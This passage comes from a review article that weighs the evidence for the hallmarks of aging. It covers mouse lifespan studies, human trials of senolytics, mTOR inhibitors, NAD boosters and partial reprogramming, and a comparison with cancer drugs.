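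*Beyond the hallmarks of aging* (2025), from the same research group, applied this distinction to the studies cited for the 2023 list. For eleven of the twelve hallmarks, between 57% and nearly 100% of the measured traits came from experiments without treated young animals, so nobody can tell which kind of effect occurred. The exception was genomic instability, where every effect was a baseline effect. Loss of proteostasis had the largest share of traits that fit a slowed rate, about a quarter. No traits fit a slowed rate for cellular senescence, and 95% could not be classified. Across all twelve hallmarks, researchers had treated young animals for 602 traits, and the intervention changed 436 of these (72%) in the young animals.

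Most of the experiments could not have detected slower aging even if it had occurred, so the undecided traits don't count against the hallmarks.

### Three interventions tested in young and old mice

Xie, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Deep phenotyping and lifetime trajectories reveal limited effects of longevity regulators*, ran the experiment that the earlier studies had left out. They first had to find out when each trait starts to change, so they measured 222 traits in male mice of six ages, from 3 to 26 months. The traits included hearing, heart rhythm, blood cells and willingness to explore. About 59% of the traits changed with age. Of these, only about 5% had changed by 5 months, while more than 60% first changed at 14 or 20 months. Mice aged 3 to 5 months could therefore represent animals before decline.

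They then took three interventions already known to lengthen the lives of mice: a mutation that disables growth hormone signalling and leaves the animals small, a mutation that cuts mTOR to a quarter of its normal level, and a diet of eating only every other day. For each one, Xie and colleagues compared treated and untreated mice in a young group, about 3 months old when testing began, and an old group, about 20 months old. They avoided older animals because the weakest untreated mice would have died by then, making the survivors look healthier than they should.

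| Intervention | Traits that change with age | Countered by the intervention | Countered more strongly in old mice | Pushed further in the direction of aging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormone mutation | 96 | 38 | 5 | 18 |
| Reduced mTOR | 117 | 56 | 11 | 15 |
| Fasting every other day | 102 | 42 | 11 | 11 |

The growth hormone mutation countered age-related changes in 38 of the 96 age-sensitive traits, so old mutants looked younger in many ways. But the effect was significantly larger in old mice than in young ones for only five of the 96 traits. Across the 38 traits, the effects in young and old mice were strongly correlated (0.83) and about equally large. For example, old mice react more slowly to a hot surface than young mice do, and the mutation makes both quicker by a similar amount.

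The mTOR result was more mixed. Reduced mTOR countered nearly half of the age-sensitive traits, and when Xie and colleagues combined all the measurements in one plot, the young and old mutants lay closer together than the young and old normal mice. But in the direct comparison of effect sizes, only 11 of the 117 traits (9%) were consistent with slower aging. For fasting, the figure was 11 of 102 (11%), and nearly half of the traits didn't respond to the diet at all.

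These percentages depend somewhat on the statistical method. A second method, which tests whether the treatment changes the gap between young and old animals, gives 10% for growth hormone, 16% for mTOR and 14% for fasting. Slowed aging is in the minority under both methods.

The true share could be higher or lower. Xie and colleagues classed an effect as a baseline effect if the difference between young and old mice was not statistically significant, so they may have missed some modest slowing of aging. But the old mice had fasted for 19 months before testing and the young mice for four weeks, so some of the apparent slowing may only reflect longer treatment. The study used males of a single strain, and several of its authors also worked on the audit by Keshavarz and colleagues, so another group should repeat the work. All three interventions also relate most directly to one hallmark, deregulated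 nutrient-sensing, though they have links to several others. Interventions such as senolytics and telomerase have not been tested in this way.

There is independent support for growth hormone. Austad and colleagues describe an experiment on Ames dwarf mice, a long-lived strain that lacks the hormone. Six weeks of growth hormone injections early in life abolished the extra lifespan, so at least part of the benefit seems to arise while the animal is still growing. A drug that blocked the hormone in adults might come too late to provide that part of the benefit, and a drug developer could not learn this from the phrase "deregulated nutrient-sensing".

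Xie and colleagues also infer from the baseline effects that a short course of treatment might help animals that are already old, since four weeks of fasting changed many traits in young mice. They would call this treating the symptoms of aging, just as a drug that improved everyone's memory would help Alzheimer's patients without affecting the disease itself. They suggest that researchers re-examine whether the hallmarks are hallmarks of aging or only "hallmarks of lifespan".

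### What happens when many drugs get the same test

The audits concern studies that López-Otín and colleagues selected for supporting a hallmark. Measuring how often promising ideas fail requires a set of experiments that includes the failures, such as those in the US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program.

Each year the programme invites scientists to suggest drugs or supplements, and it feeds the chosen ones to mice at three sites, in Maine, Michigan and Texas. The mice come from a four-way cross, so they differ genetically, which makes a result less likely to depend on the traits of one inbred strain. The programme tests both sexes, in numbers that give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan even if one site produces no data that year. It publishes the lifespans whatever the outcome.

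Austad and colleagues report that, by 2026, 14 agents or combinations had significantly lengthened life in at least one sex, although their table of successes has 15 rows. Miller, one of the three authors, has helped run the programme's experiments. Rapamycin has the largest effect of any single drug, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, brought the gain in males to 29%. Acarbose alone raised median lifespan by 22% in males but only 5% in females.

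Nine of the 14 worked only in males. This was unexpected because most of the harms of aging affect both sexes. Canagliflozin lengthened males' lives by 14% but shortened the lives of females that started it at 16 months. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, so a dose that suited the males may have poisoned the females. The listed hallmarks are the same for both sexes, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the list.

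Rapamycin worked about as well when mice started it in late middle age as when they took it throughout adult life. Austad and colleagues, like most of their field, had assumed that treatment must begin early because damage accumulates. If a drug can still reduce the risk of death so much at 20 months, then either the accumulated damage matters less than the 2013 list implied, or rapamycin helps an old body cope with it.

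Only about 15% of the agents approved for testing lengthen life significantly at the first dose tried. Metformin, nicotinamide riboside (a supplement related to vitamin B3) and alpha-ketoglutarate had all lengthened mouse lives in other laboratories, but the programme could not reproduce any of the three results. Whether an agent appears to fail also depends on the statistical test. The standard test assumes that a treatment changes the risk of death by the same proportion at every age. In *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test*, Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the programme's data with a test that gives more weight to early deaths, and metformin and four other agents appeared to be effective. A drug that prevents early deaths without helping the oldest mice may be useful, but it is a weaker candidate for slowing aging.

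### Fisetin and the senescence hallmark

Fisetin, a compound found in strawberries and other plants, let the programme test a hallmark directly. It is a proposed senolytic, one of a class of drugs that doctors have also begun to try in people. Yousefzadeh and colleagues had earlier reported that fisetin cleared senescent cells from old mice and raised their median lifespan from 27 to 30 months, but their lifespan experiment had only eight treated mice and eight controls.

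In *Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice* (2023), Harrison, Strong and colleagues, including Yousefzadeh, repeated the fisetin test with more than 130 mice of each sex in each treatment group. From 20 months of age, the mice ate fisetin at a slightly higher dose than in the earlier test, either continuously or for three days in every fourteen. Neither schedule changed lifespan significantly in either sex.

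The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about fisetin given in food but very little about whether removing senescent cells helps, because the drug apparently did not remove them. Harrison and colleagues measured p16, a gene that is more active in senescent cells. Its activity rose with age in the liver, kidney and brain, as they expected, but fisetin did not lower it in any of these organs. They also could not reliably detect the drug in the animals' blood.

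### Where the drugs came from

The programme's record also gives some idea of whether the hallmarks lead people to effective drugs. Harrison and colleagues explain why they chose each of the seven agents in their 2023 paper. They cite mechanisms and earlier experiments but don't sort the agents by hallmark, so the matches in the third column below are approximate.

| Agent | Main reasons for testing it | Closest hallmark | Effect on lifespan |
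|---|---|---|---|
| Astaxanthin | An antioxidant that protects mitochondria; lengthened life in yeast and worms | Mitochondrial dysfunction | 12% longer in males; not confirmed in a later test |
| Meclizine | A travel-sickness drug that inhibits mTOR, as rapamycin does | Deregulated nutrient-sensing | 8% longer in males; not confirmed in a later test |
| Fisetin | Cleared senescent cells in an earlier study | Cellular senescence | None |
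| SG1002 | Releases hydrogen sulfide, which may explain part of the benefit of eating less | Deregulated nutrient-sensing | None |
| Dimethyl fumarate | Increases the number of mitochondria and reduces inflammation | Mitochondrial dysfunction | None, at about a third of the intended dose |
| Mycophenolic acid | Prevents transplant rejection, as rapamycin does; let yeast cells divide more often | No clear match | None |
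| 4-phenylbutyrate | Lengthened life in flies; reduces inflammation | Chronic inflammation | None in males; 2% shorter in females |

Six of the seven agents fit a hallmark. Two of those six lengthened life at first, but Austad and colleagues report that both failed when the programme retested them. Seven agents are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how broad the hallmarks are. Almost any plausible drug fits one, so a fit does little to distinguish drugs that work from those that don't.

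The programme began testing its best drugs before the list was published. In 2009, four years before López-Otín and colleagues published the hallmarks, it reported that rapamycin lengthened life in mice. *Acarbose, 17-α-estradiol, and nordihydroguaiaretic acid extend mouse lifespan preferentially in males* appeared within about a year after the list, but a mouse lifespan study takes three to four years, so those animals must have been on their diets well before the list came out. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* explains that outside scientists had proposed the agents. In its first 11 years, the programme began testing 30 of them and published significant effects for six.

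Knowledge of mechanisms did play a part. Biologists had found by the early 2000s that worms and flies with less active versions of the mTOR gene live longer. That made rapamycin an obvious drug to try in mice, because it inhibits the mTOR protein, whose name originally stood for "mammalian target of rapamycin". Meclizine then entered the programme because rapamycin had worked. This success came from research on one particular protein. The hallmark "deregulated nutrient-sensing" came later and summarises that research, among other things.

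The mechanism is less clear for other agents. 17-α-estradiol, a relative of the hormone estrogen with weak feminising effects, lengthens male lives by 19%, but Austad and colleagues say only that it presumably acts on steroid-sensitive cells somewhere in the body. The oldest treatment is eating less. Researchers discovered in 1935 that it makes rats live longer, and they still disagree about why.

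### Evidence that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer

About 80% of the programme's mice die of cancer, so Keshavarz and colleagues' objection applies to its successes too. Austad and colleagues reply that a drug that only prevented cancer would not change the other signs of aging, whereas rapamycin does.

Their best evidence comes from mice killed for examination at 22 months, when most would still have been alive. Pathologists looked at ten kinds of tissue damage that become more common with age, many of which rarely kill a mouse. Nine were less common in mice given rapamycin, and the difference was significant for five, which were in the liver, adrenal glands, heart, tendons and lining of the womb. Other studies report that rapamycin delays the loss of hearing, kidney function and mental abilities. Canagliflozin also reduces damage in several organs in male mice, but not in females,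 whose lives it does not lengthen.

This is good evidence that rapamycin does more in mice than treat cancer. It is harder to say whether it shows slower aging, because the comparison at 22 months had no young treated group. Baseline effects are less of a concern for lesions that young mice rarely have, because the drug has almost nothing to reduce at that age. But rapamycin might restrain a lesion's growth without stopping its cause, just as a drug that stops cells dividing can shrink a tumour without removing its mutations. Keshavarz and colleagues cite an earlier rapamycin experiment that included young mice, in which few effects were confined to old animals.

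The two sides also use somewhat different standards. For Austad and colleagues, a drug slows aging if it delays many kinds of decline at once. Xie and colleagues look for a smaller gap between young and old in each trait. Rapamycin does well by the first standard and poorly by the second. A mouse that hears better at 22 months benefits either way, but scientists can use only the second standard to tell whether the drug has reached a cause of aging.

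### Starting from the treatments that work

Austad and colleagues propose looking for drugs without a list of causes. They begin with mice that are known to live longer, look for traits those mice share, and call such a trait an aging rate indicator. An indicator need not change with age or cause anything. It only has to differ between normal mice and many, preferably all, kinds of slow-aging mice.

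They compare an aging rate indicator to a car's speedometer, because it should give the rate of aging in one reading, even in a young animal. The usual biomarkers are more like an odometer. They show how far aging has progressed, so a researcher has to measure them twice, some time apart, to work out the rate.

The 12 candidates so far come from ten kinds of long-lived mice: one group on a low-calorie diet, five with single-gene mutations and four on drugs. Compared with normal mice, most of these animals have lower mTOR activity in several organs, fewer inflammatory immune cells in their fat, and more of two proteins that protect brain cells or help the brain make new ones. One exception is that rapamycin, the most effective drug, doesn't raise levels of a heat-producing protein in white fat, although the other interventions do.

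If the indicators work, they would save much time and money. A lifespan study costs $100,000 to $300,000. Measuring the indicators takes 10 to 20 mice of each sex per group and eight months of treatment, and costs about one-twentieth as much.

In one test of the approach, Badenoch and colleagues measured 1,051 substances in the blood of mice on a low-calorie diet or one of four life-lengthening drugs. They trained a computer model on untreated mice and four of the five treatments, then tested it on the fifth. For males, it correctly predicted a longer life every time. But it also predicted longer lives for females on 17-α-estradiol and canagliflozin, which don't lengthen female lives. Austad and colleagues think this suggests that the sexes share some of the changes. For someone choosing drugs, these predictions are false positives, and because about 85% of agents fail, a screen is useful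 only if it can identify the failures. Austad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the approach on drugs that don't work.

Most of the published work on the indicators comes from a single laboratory and one stock of mice. It also assumes that a mouse which lives longer is aging more slowly, which Keshavarz and colleagues reject. When an indicator changes in a young mouse, long before any decline, Austad and colleagues interpret the change as slower aging, while Xie and colleagues would suspect a baseline effect. Researchers could test this by measuring the indicators in young adults and following the same animals into old age to see whether those with "slow" readings decline more slowly. Austad and colleagues list this experiment among the work still to be done.

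## Human trials of treatments aimed at aging mechanisms

Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows aging in people, as Austad and colleagues acknowledge. Companies and universities have tested treatments aimed at several hallmarks of aging, usually in patients with a single disease such as arthritis or glaucoma. Many of these trials missed their main goal.

A trial can fail for three reasons. The mechanism may not cause the patients' illness, or may no longer matter by the time treatment starts. The drug may not have changed the mechanism. Or the trial may have been too small or too short to detect a real benefit, or may have measured the wrong thing. Only the first reason counts against the hallmark. To find out which reason applies, researchers have to measure both the target in the treated tissue and the patients' health, which they have rarely done.

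### Testing for slower aging

A human lifespan study would take decades, so researchers need a measure that responds to treatment quickly and predicts later health. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, formulas that estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Chmielewski and Strzelec (2026), in *The Hallmarks of Aging: From Molecular Mechanisms to Clinical Translation*, point out that some clocks predict age in years while others predict death. The readings can also shift after surgery, an infection or a pregnancy. A drug may therefore lower a clock reading without improving the person's future health.

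Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy people at about age 55 or 60, and again ten years later, to see which substances in the first sample predicted how fast each person declined. Even if such a study began now, drug trials could not use the results until the second half of the 2030s.

Until then, a trial can show that a drug relieves a disease or changes a marker, but not that it slows aging. A failed trial doesn't rule out an effect on aging either, because a drug that does nothing for knee pain might still slow decline elsewhere in the body without anyone noticing.

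*Metformin as a Tool to Target Aging* (Barzilai, Crandall and colleagues, 2016) describes TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), a proposed trial that would get around the problem by tracking diseases. About 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes would take metformin, a common diabetes drug, or a placebo for around six years. The composite main endpoint is the time until a participant has a cardiovascular event, develops cancer or dementia, or dies. Slowing aging should delay all of these, so a delay in only one may mean the drug is treating a single disease.

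A composite also makes a trial more practical. If each of four events happened to 2% of participants a year, counting all four would give researchers nearly four times as many events as counting one. The drawback, as with the mouse studies, is that one disease could account for the whole result. A drug that only prevented heart attacks could improve the composite, so researchers would have to check that it also delayed the other diseases.

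TAME has not started because its organisers have not raised the tens of millions of dollars it needs. Metformin is a cheap generic, so no company could expect to earn back the cost of a trial. The scientific case has also weakened since 2016. The National Institute on Aging's mouse programme could not confirm by its standard test that metformin lengthens life, and Chmielewski and Strzelec find no evidence that it slows aging in humans.

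### Senolytics

Unity Biotechnology, a Californian company founded to treat diseases of aging, tried to kill senescent cells in arthritic knees. Its drug UBX0101 stops the protein MDM2 from inhibiting p53, a protein that can make a cell destroy itself. In mice, according to *Advances and Challenges in the Pursuit of Disease-Modifying Osteoarthritis Drugs*, putting senescent cells into healthy joints caused joint disease, and injecting UBX0101 into injured joints cleared such cells and eased the symptoms.

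In the phase 2 trial, 183 patients with moderate to severe knee pain received one injection of either a placebo or the drug at one of three doses. The main endpoint was the change in pain after 12 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 4. UNITY Biotechnology (2020) reported that pain fell by 1.02 points with the placebo and by 0.92, 1.05 and 1.02 points with the low, middle and high doses.

The published P values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for each comparison, so the drug is unlikely to have beaten the placebo by more than about a third of a point. The trial could have missed a smaller advantage, especially because the placebo response was "both large in magnitude and long in duration", according to a remark to investors quoted in Xconomy's *Unity Biotech Arthritis Drug Flunks Phase 2, Spelling Program’s End*. The main endpoint was pain, so slowing damage to the joint would not have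 counted as a success.

It is also unclear whether the drug killed many senescent cells in human knees. After a phase 1 study, Unity Biotechnology (2019) announced a decrease in pain and changes in some of the inflammatory substances that senescent cells release. But Fierce Biotech's *Buzzy anti-aging biotech Unity drops leading program after flop, shares in freefall* reports that the drug was not statistically better than placebo in the second part of that study. *Osteoclasts and osteoarthritis*, a review, states that UBX0101 failed to eliminate senescent cells in phase 2, but Unity's announcement of the 12-week results does not include a count of these cells.

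The proposed mechanism could also be wrong. Senescent cells may help start joint disease after an injury, as in the mice, without causing pain in people who have had arthritis for years. All three explanations remain possible, and the trial rules out only a large effect on pain from a single injection. Despite that result, *Insights into the therapeutic strategies for aging and aging-associated diseases*, a 2026 review, states that UBX0101 improves osteoarthritis.

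Unity then tested UBX1325, which blocks Bcl-xL, a protein that keeps senescent cells alive, in two eye diseases in which blood vessels damage the retina. Each trial had fewer than 100 patients. Doctors already treat both diseases with aflibercept, a drug that blocks VEGF, so two of the trials tested whether UBX1325 was non-inferior, meaning not worse than aflibercept by more than a margin set in advance.

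UBX1325 missed that standard both times. *Exploring new horizons in neovascular age-related macular degeneration* reports that the drug fell short at 24 weeks in wet macular degeneration, though 52% of the treated patients had needed no additional VEGF blocker by then. BioWorld reported in March 2025 that the drug had missed its main endpoint against aflibercept in diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. The drug may still have had some effect in both diseases, because a treatment can be worse than aflibercept and still better than none.

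An earlier trial in diabetic macular edema compared UBX1325 with a sham injection. After 48 weeks, treated patients had gained an average of 6.6 letters on an eye chart, compared with 0.6 in the sham group. Five letters make a line on the chart, so this would be a worthwhile gain if it were real. But *Diabetic macular edema (DME)* reports a P value of 0.12, so a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. *Cellular senescence in diabetic retinopathy* is too generous in calling the trial the first clinical proof of concept for senolytics in diabetic eye disease. The most likely problem is that the trial was too small. Even a clear benefit would be hard to credit to removing senescent cells in general, because the ones in retinal blood vessels secrete VEGF, which doctors can block directly.

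The most studied senolytic treatment in people combines dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with quercetin, a plant compound. Patients usually take it for a few days at a time, because senescent cells are thought to need weeks to build up again. In a small study of diabetic kidney disease, the combination reduced the number of senescent cells in fat and skin, according to *Insights into the therapeutic strategies for aging and aging-associated diseases*. This is rare direct evidence that a senolytic reached its target in people, but it doesn't show that the treatment helped their kidneys. Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, performed better on physical tests after treatment, but the study was small and had no control group. An early trial in Alzheimer's disease mainly tested whether the treatment was safe and feasible.

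In the best test so far, *Effects of intermittent senolytic therapy on bone metabolism in postmenopausal women*, Farr, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 women to repeated short courses of dasatinib and quercetin or to no treatment. Bone constantly breaks down and re-forms. The main endpoint, a blood marker of bone breakdown at 20 weeks, did not differ between the groups. A marker of bone formation rose by 16% after two and four weeks, but the difference had disappeared by week 20.

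Farr and colleagues also looked separately at the third of women whose immune cells had the most active p16, the same senescence marker as in the mouse test of fisetin. Among them, the treatment raised the formation marker by 34% and lowered the breakdown marker by 11%, both at two weeks. These results would fit if senolytics help only people with many senescent cells to remove, in which case the mechanism is right and the trial enrolled too many women who could not benefit. But the subgroup had only about 20 women, treated and untreated combined, and large differences often appear by chance in groups that small. A new trial limited to women with high p16 could show whether this explanation is correct.

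Fisetin has also had a human trial, although it did not lengthen the lives of mice. *Modeling treatment of osteoarthritis with standard therapy and senolytic drugs* describes a trial in which 74 people with knee arthritis took fisetin or a placebo for two days, then for two more after a 28-day break. The main endpoint was safety, and the drug caused no serious side effects. The paper describes better results on four tests of physical function after six months as promising. These were among several secondary measures, so they are a reason for another trial rather than evidence that fisetin works.

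### mTOR inhibitors

Rapamycin is the most effective single drug in the mouse programme, but it suppresses the immune system at the doses that transplant patients take. Lower doses of mTOR inhibitors might instead strengthen the immune system in older people. resTORbio tested this with RTB101, which Novartis had first developed as a cancer drug, and used respiratory infections as a measure of immune function.

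*Targeting the biology of ageing with mTOR inhibitors to improve immune function in older adults* (Mannick, Teo and colleagues, 2021) reports both main trials of an mTOR inhibitor. In the phase 2b trial, 19% of people taking 10 mg once a day had a laboratory-confirmed respiratory infection, compared with 28% on placebo. In the phase 3 trial, about 1,000 people aged 65 or over took the same dose or a placebo for 16 weeks, and 26% of the treated group and 25% of the placebo group fell ill.

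The two trials measured different outcomes. The main endpoint in phase 3 was respiratory illness judged by symptoms, whether or not a laboratory found an infection. If only half of those illnesses were infections of the kind that RTB101 can prevent, and it prevented a third of those infections, the overall illness rate would fall from 25% to about 21%. A trial of this size would miss that difference more often than not.

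A simpler explanation is that the phase 2b result was a fluke. That trial tested several doses and combinations, and the higher dose of RTB101 did not work. The phase 3 figures also did not lean slightly in the drug's favour, as one might expect if it prevented infections. It is less likely that the drug missed its target altogether, because in phase 2b it raised the activity of genes that defend against viruses, as Chmielewski and Strzelec note. The remaining possibilities are that the mechanism was wrong, because the extra gene activity may be too weak to keep people well, or that the endpoint was too broad to show the benefit.

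The PEARL trial tested rapamycin itself in healthy people. Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* that 114 participants completed 48 weeks on a weekly dose of 5 mg, 10 mg or placebo. The main endpoint, visceral fat (the fat around the internal organs), did not change significantly. Side effects were about as common in all three groups. Women on 10 mg gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but men did not. The trial made many such comparisons, so these differences may be due to chance.

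PEARL provides very little evidence about aging. Visceral fat is a risk factor for several diseases, but a drug could slow aging without reducing it. The participants also took capsules from a compounding pharmacy, which makes medicines to order, and absorbed only about a third as much rapamycin as they would have from standard tablets. The drug may therefore have barely acted on its target, and even if it did act, the trial may have been unable to detect a benefit. The trial does give some reassurance about the safety of a year of low-dose treatment, but only at the low levels that reached the blood.

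### NAD boosters

NAD is a molecule that cells need to release energy from food and to repair DNA. Its level seems to fall with age in some tissues, and supplements such as nicotinamide riboside are meant to restore it. These supplements relate to several hallmarks of aging, including mitochondrial dysfunction and deregulated nutrient-sensing.

Chmielewski and Strzelec conclude that the supplements produce consistent biochemical changes in people but inconsistent benefits. In *Nicotinamide Riboside Augments the Aged Human Skeletal Muscle NAD+ Metabolome* (2019), Elhassan, Kluckova and colleagues gave 12 older men the supplement for three weeks and a placebo for another three. Several products of NAD metabolism rose in the men's muscles, but mitochondrial function did not improve.

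That makes a missed target a less plausible explanation here than for UBX0101. Something other than a shortage of NAD may have limited these men's muscles, in which case the treatment targeted the wrong mechanism for them. The trial may also have been too small and too short, with 12 men over three weeks, to reveal a gradual improvement.

People with a disease may benefit more. McDermott, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *Nicotinamide riboside for peripheral artery disease*, tested the supplement in 90 people whose narrowed leg arteries made walking difficult. After six months, those taking it did better than the placebo group by about 18 metres in a six-minute walk. The trial used a lenient statistical threshold, so the result needs repeating. The result also concerns blood supply to the legs, and healthy older people may not benefit.

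### Partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming is the newest of these approaches to reach patients, and the most direct attempt to reverse one of the hallmarks of aging, in this case epigenetic alterations. It is based on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers activate the genes only briefly, or leave one out, to try to ensure that a nerve cell, for example, remains a nerve cell.

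Life Biosciences, co-founded by the aging researcher David Sinclair, is testing a treatment called ER-100 for damage to the optic nerve. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported the first treatment in June 2026. A doctor injects the eye with harmless viruses that carry three of Yamanaka's four genes and a switch. The switch keeps the genes on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so stopping the pills should turn them off. The company left out the fourth gene, *MYC*, which is known for its role in cancer.

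The phase 1 trial of ER-100 plans to treat 18 people aged 40 to 85, according to FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*. The first patients have glaucoma, and later ones will have optic nerve damage from a sudden loss of blood flow. The main endpoint is safety. The first person at each new dose waits 28 days while an independent board reviews the data, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for safety in people with glaucoma*.

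Results from the first three patients came out in October 2026. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. The Russian science site N + 1 gave more detail in Lishchuk (2026), *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*. The patients received the lowest dose in one eye and took doxycycline for 56 days. None had a serious side effect. On a test that measures the faintest light a person can see at many points across the visual field, two patients improved by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points. The safety board has recommended tripling the dose.

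An apparent success needs as much scrutiny as a failure. The trial had no control group, patients and doctors knew who was being treated, and people often do better on this test with practice. Scores in glaucoma also vary from visit to visit. Researchers can't sample a patient's retina to check whether its epigenetic marks became younger, so even a real improvement would not show that reprogramming caused it in the intended way. The result mainly justifies testing the next dose.

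The eye is also a relatively low-risk place to start, because the treated nerve cells do not divide and most of the virus stays where the doctor puts it. Chmielewski and Strzelec list cancer and loss of cell identity among the risks of reprogramming, and know of no clinical study that establishes its safety throughout the body.

### Where the successes came from

Some drugs that act on listed mechanisms have worked against single diseases. The largest trial, CANTOS, tested an antibody against the inflammatory signal IL-1β in about 10,000 people who had survived a heart attack and still had signs of inflammation. The middle dose cut further heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 15%. It also increased fatal infections, and total deaths did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence that inflammation helps to cause heart disease, but the aging list did not prompt the trial.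 CANTOS grew out of research on diseased arteries and began in 2011, two years before the list appeared.

Some people inherit faults that leave their telomeres extremely short, and their bone marrow can fail. Chmielewski and Strzelec describe a study in which such patients took danazol, a synthetic hormone, and then had better blood counts and slower telomere loss. Doctors had already been using related hormones to treat bone marrow failure for decades. Danazol has many other effects, so the better blood counts may not have come from its effect on telomeres.

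Nintedanib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, shows that a treatment can be linked to a hallmark of aging after it has been developed. Researchers first developed it for solid tumours, and regulators approved it for the lung disease in 2014. It has since been found to kill senescent lung cells in a dish, according to *Cellular senescence in diabetic retinopathy*. Someone who saw it in a table of senolytics today might assume that the senescence hallmark had led to its development.

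Rentosertib, another drug for pulmonary fibrosis, is the best candidate for a success that the list did help produce. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose drug targets, designed it to block an enzyme called TNIK. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested it for 12 weeks in 71 patients, with safety as the main endpoint. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo lost 20. Untreated patients typically lose 130 to 210 millilitres a year, so the gain would matter if it lasted. However, fewer than 20 people took that dose.

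Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics*, present rentosertib as an example of drug design based on the hallmarks. They work for Insilico and have a commercial interest in the approach. They link the drug to five of the twelve hallmarks and to tissue stiffening, which is not on the list. Such a broad match does not show which process, if any, explains the improvement in patients' breathing. TNIK, the drug's target, also contributes to scarring, so a search limited to fibrosis might have found it too.

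## Cancer drugs and the hallmarks they act on

Cancer is a better test of a hallmarks list than aging is. Regulators have approved drugs that act on most of the hallmarks, and doctors have followed some treated patients for ten years or more. We can also check whether a hallmark was already on the list when scientists linked a drug's target to cancer, because the dates are well documented.

The table covers the eight hallmarks and two enabling characteristics of the 2011 edition. It lists one prominent drug for each, except for growth signals, where it lists three because most targeted drugs act there. "Progression" means the tumour grew or spread, or the patient died.

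| Hallmark and year listed | Drug (target) | Target linked to cancer | US approval | Result in a main trial | On the list first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth signals, 2000 | Trastuzumab (HER2) | Mid-1980s | 1998 | Median survival 25 months v 20 | No |
| Growth signals, 2000 | Imatinib (BCR-ABL) | 1980s | 2001 | 83% alive after ten years | No |
| Growth signals, 2000 | Vemurafenib (BRAF) | 2002 | 2011 | Median survival 13.6 months v 10.3 | Yes |
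| Antigrowth signals, 2000 | Palbociclib (CDK4 and CDK6) | Early 1990s | 2015 | 25 months before progression v 14.5; no clear gain in survival | No |
| Cell death, 2000 | Venetoclax (BCL-2) | Mid-1980s | 2016 | 85% without progression at two years v 36% | No |
| Limitless replication, 2000 | Imetelstat (telomerase) | By 1994 | 2024 | 40% free of transfusions for eight weeks v 15% | No |
| Blood vessels, 2000 | Bevacizumab (VEGF) | Around 1990 | 2004 | Median survival 20.3 months v 15.6 | No |
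| Invasion and metastasis, 2000 | Marimastat (matrix metalloproteinases) | Around 1980 | Never | Median survival 165.5 days v 164 | No |
| Genome instability, 2000 | Olaparib (PARP) | 2005 | 2014 | 67% alive after seven years v 47% | Yes |
| Metabolism, 2011 | Vorasidenib (mutant IDH) | 2008 | 2024 | 28 months before progression v 11 | No |
| Immune evasion, 2011 | Ipilimumab (CTLA-4) | 1996 | 2011 | Median survival 10 months v 6 | No |
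| Inflammation, 2011 | Canakinumab (IL-1β) | Early 2000s | Not for cancer | No significant benefit after lung surgery | No |

For two of the twelve drugs, the key finding came after the list, but both findings came from other research. British scientists found the BRAF mutation in 2002 while sequencing genes from tumours. They looked at BRAF because biologists had worked out before 2000 that it relays growth signals from Ras. PARP inhibitors already existed as a way to strengthen chemotherapy when two groups reported in 2005 that the drugs kill cells with faulty *BRCA* genes. Those groups reasoned from the details of DNA repair.

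The count is a slightly unfair test of the list, because a drug often takes more than ten years to develop, so few of those approved by 2011 could have started with a list published in 2000. But newer drugs tend to have old targets too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first drug against a mutant Ras protein, sotorasib, in 2021. Scientists had found mutated Ras genes in human tumours in 1982, and Hanahan and Weinberg used Ras as a main example in 2000. The drug took so long because the protein's smooth shape seemed to leave nowhere for a drug to bind, until chemists found a pocket in 2013.

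### Three drugs against growth signals

Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer in which two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, joining two genes. The joined gene makes BCR-ABL, an enzyme that keeps white blood cells dividing, and imatinib blocks it.

The main trial opened in June 2000, five months after the list appeared, and compared imatinib with interferon plus a chemotherapy drug. *From fatal disease to functional cure* reports that after a median of 19 months, doctors could no longer find the abnormal chromosome in 73.8% of patients on imatinib, compared with 8.5% of the comparison group. Most of the comparison group then switched to imatinib, so we cannot tell from the trial exactly how much the drug extends life. But about 83% of the imatinib group were alive after ten years, while median survival had once been three to five years, according to *Four Decades of Molecular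 Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*.

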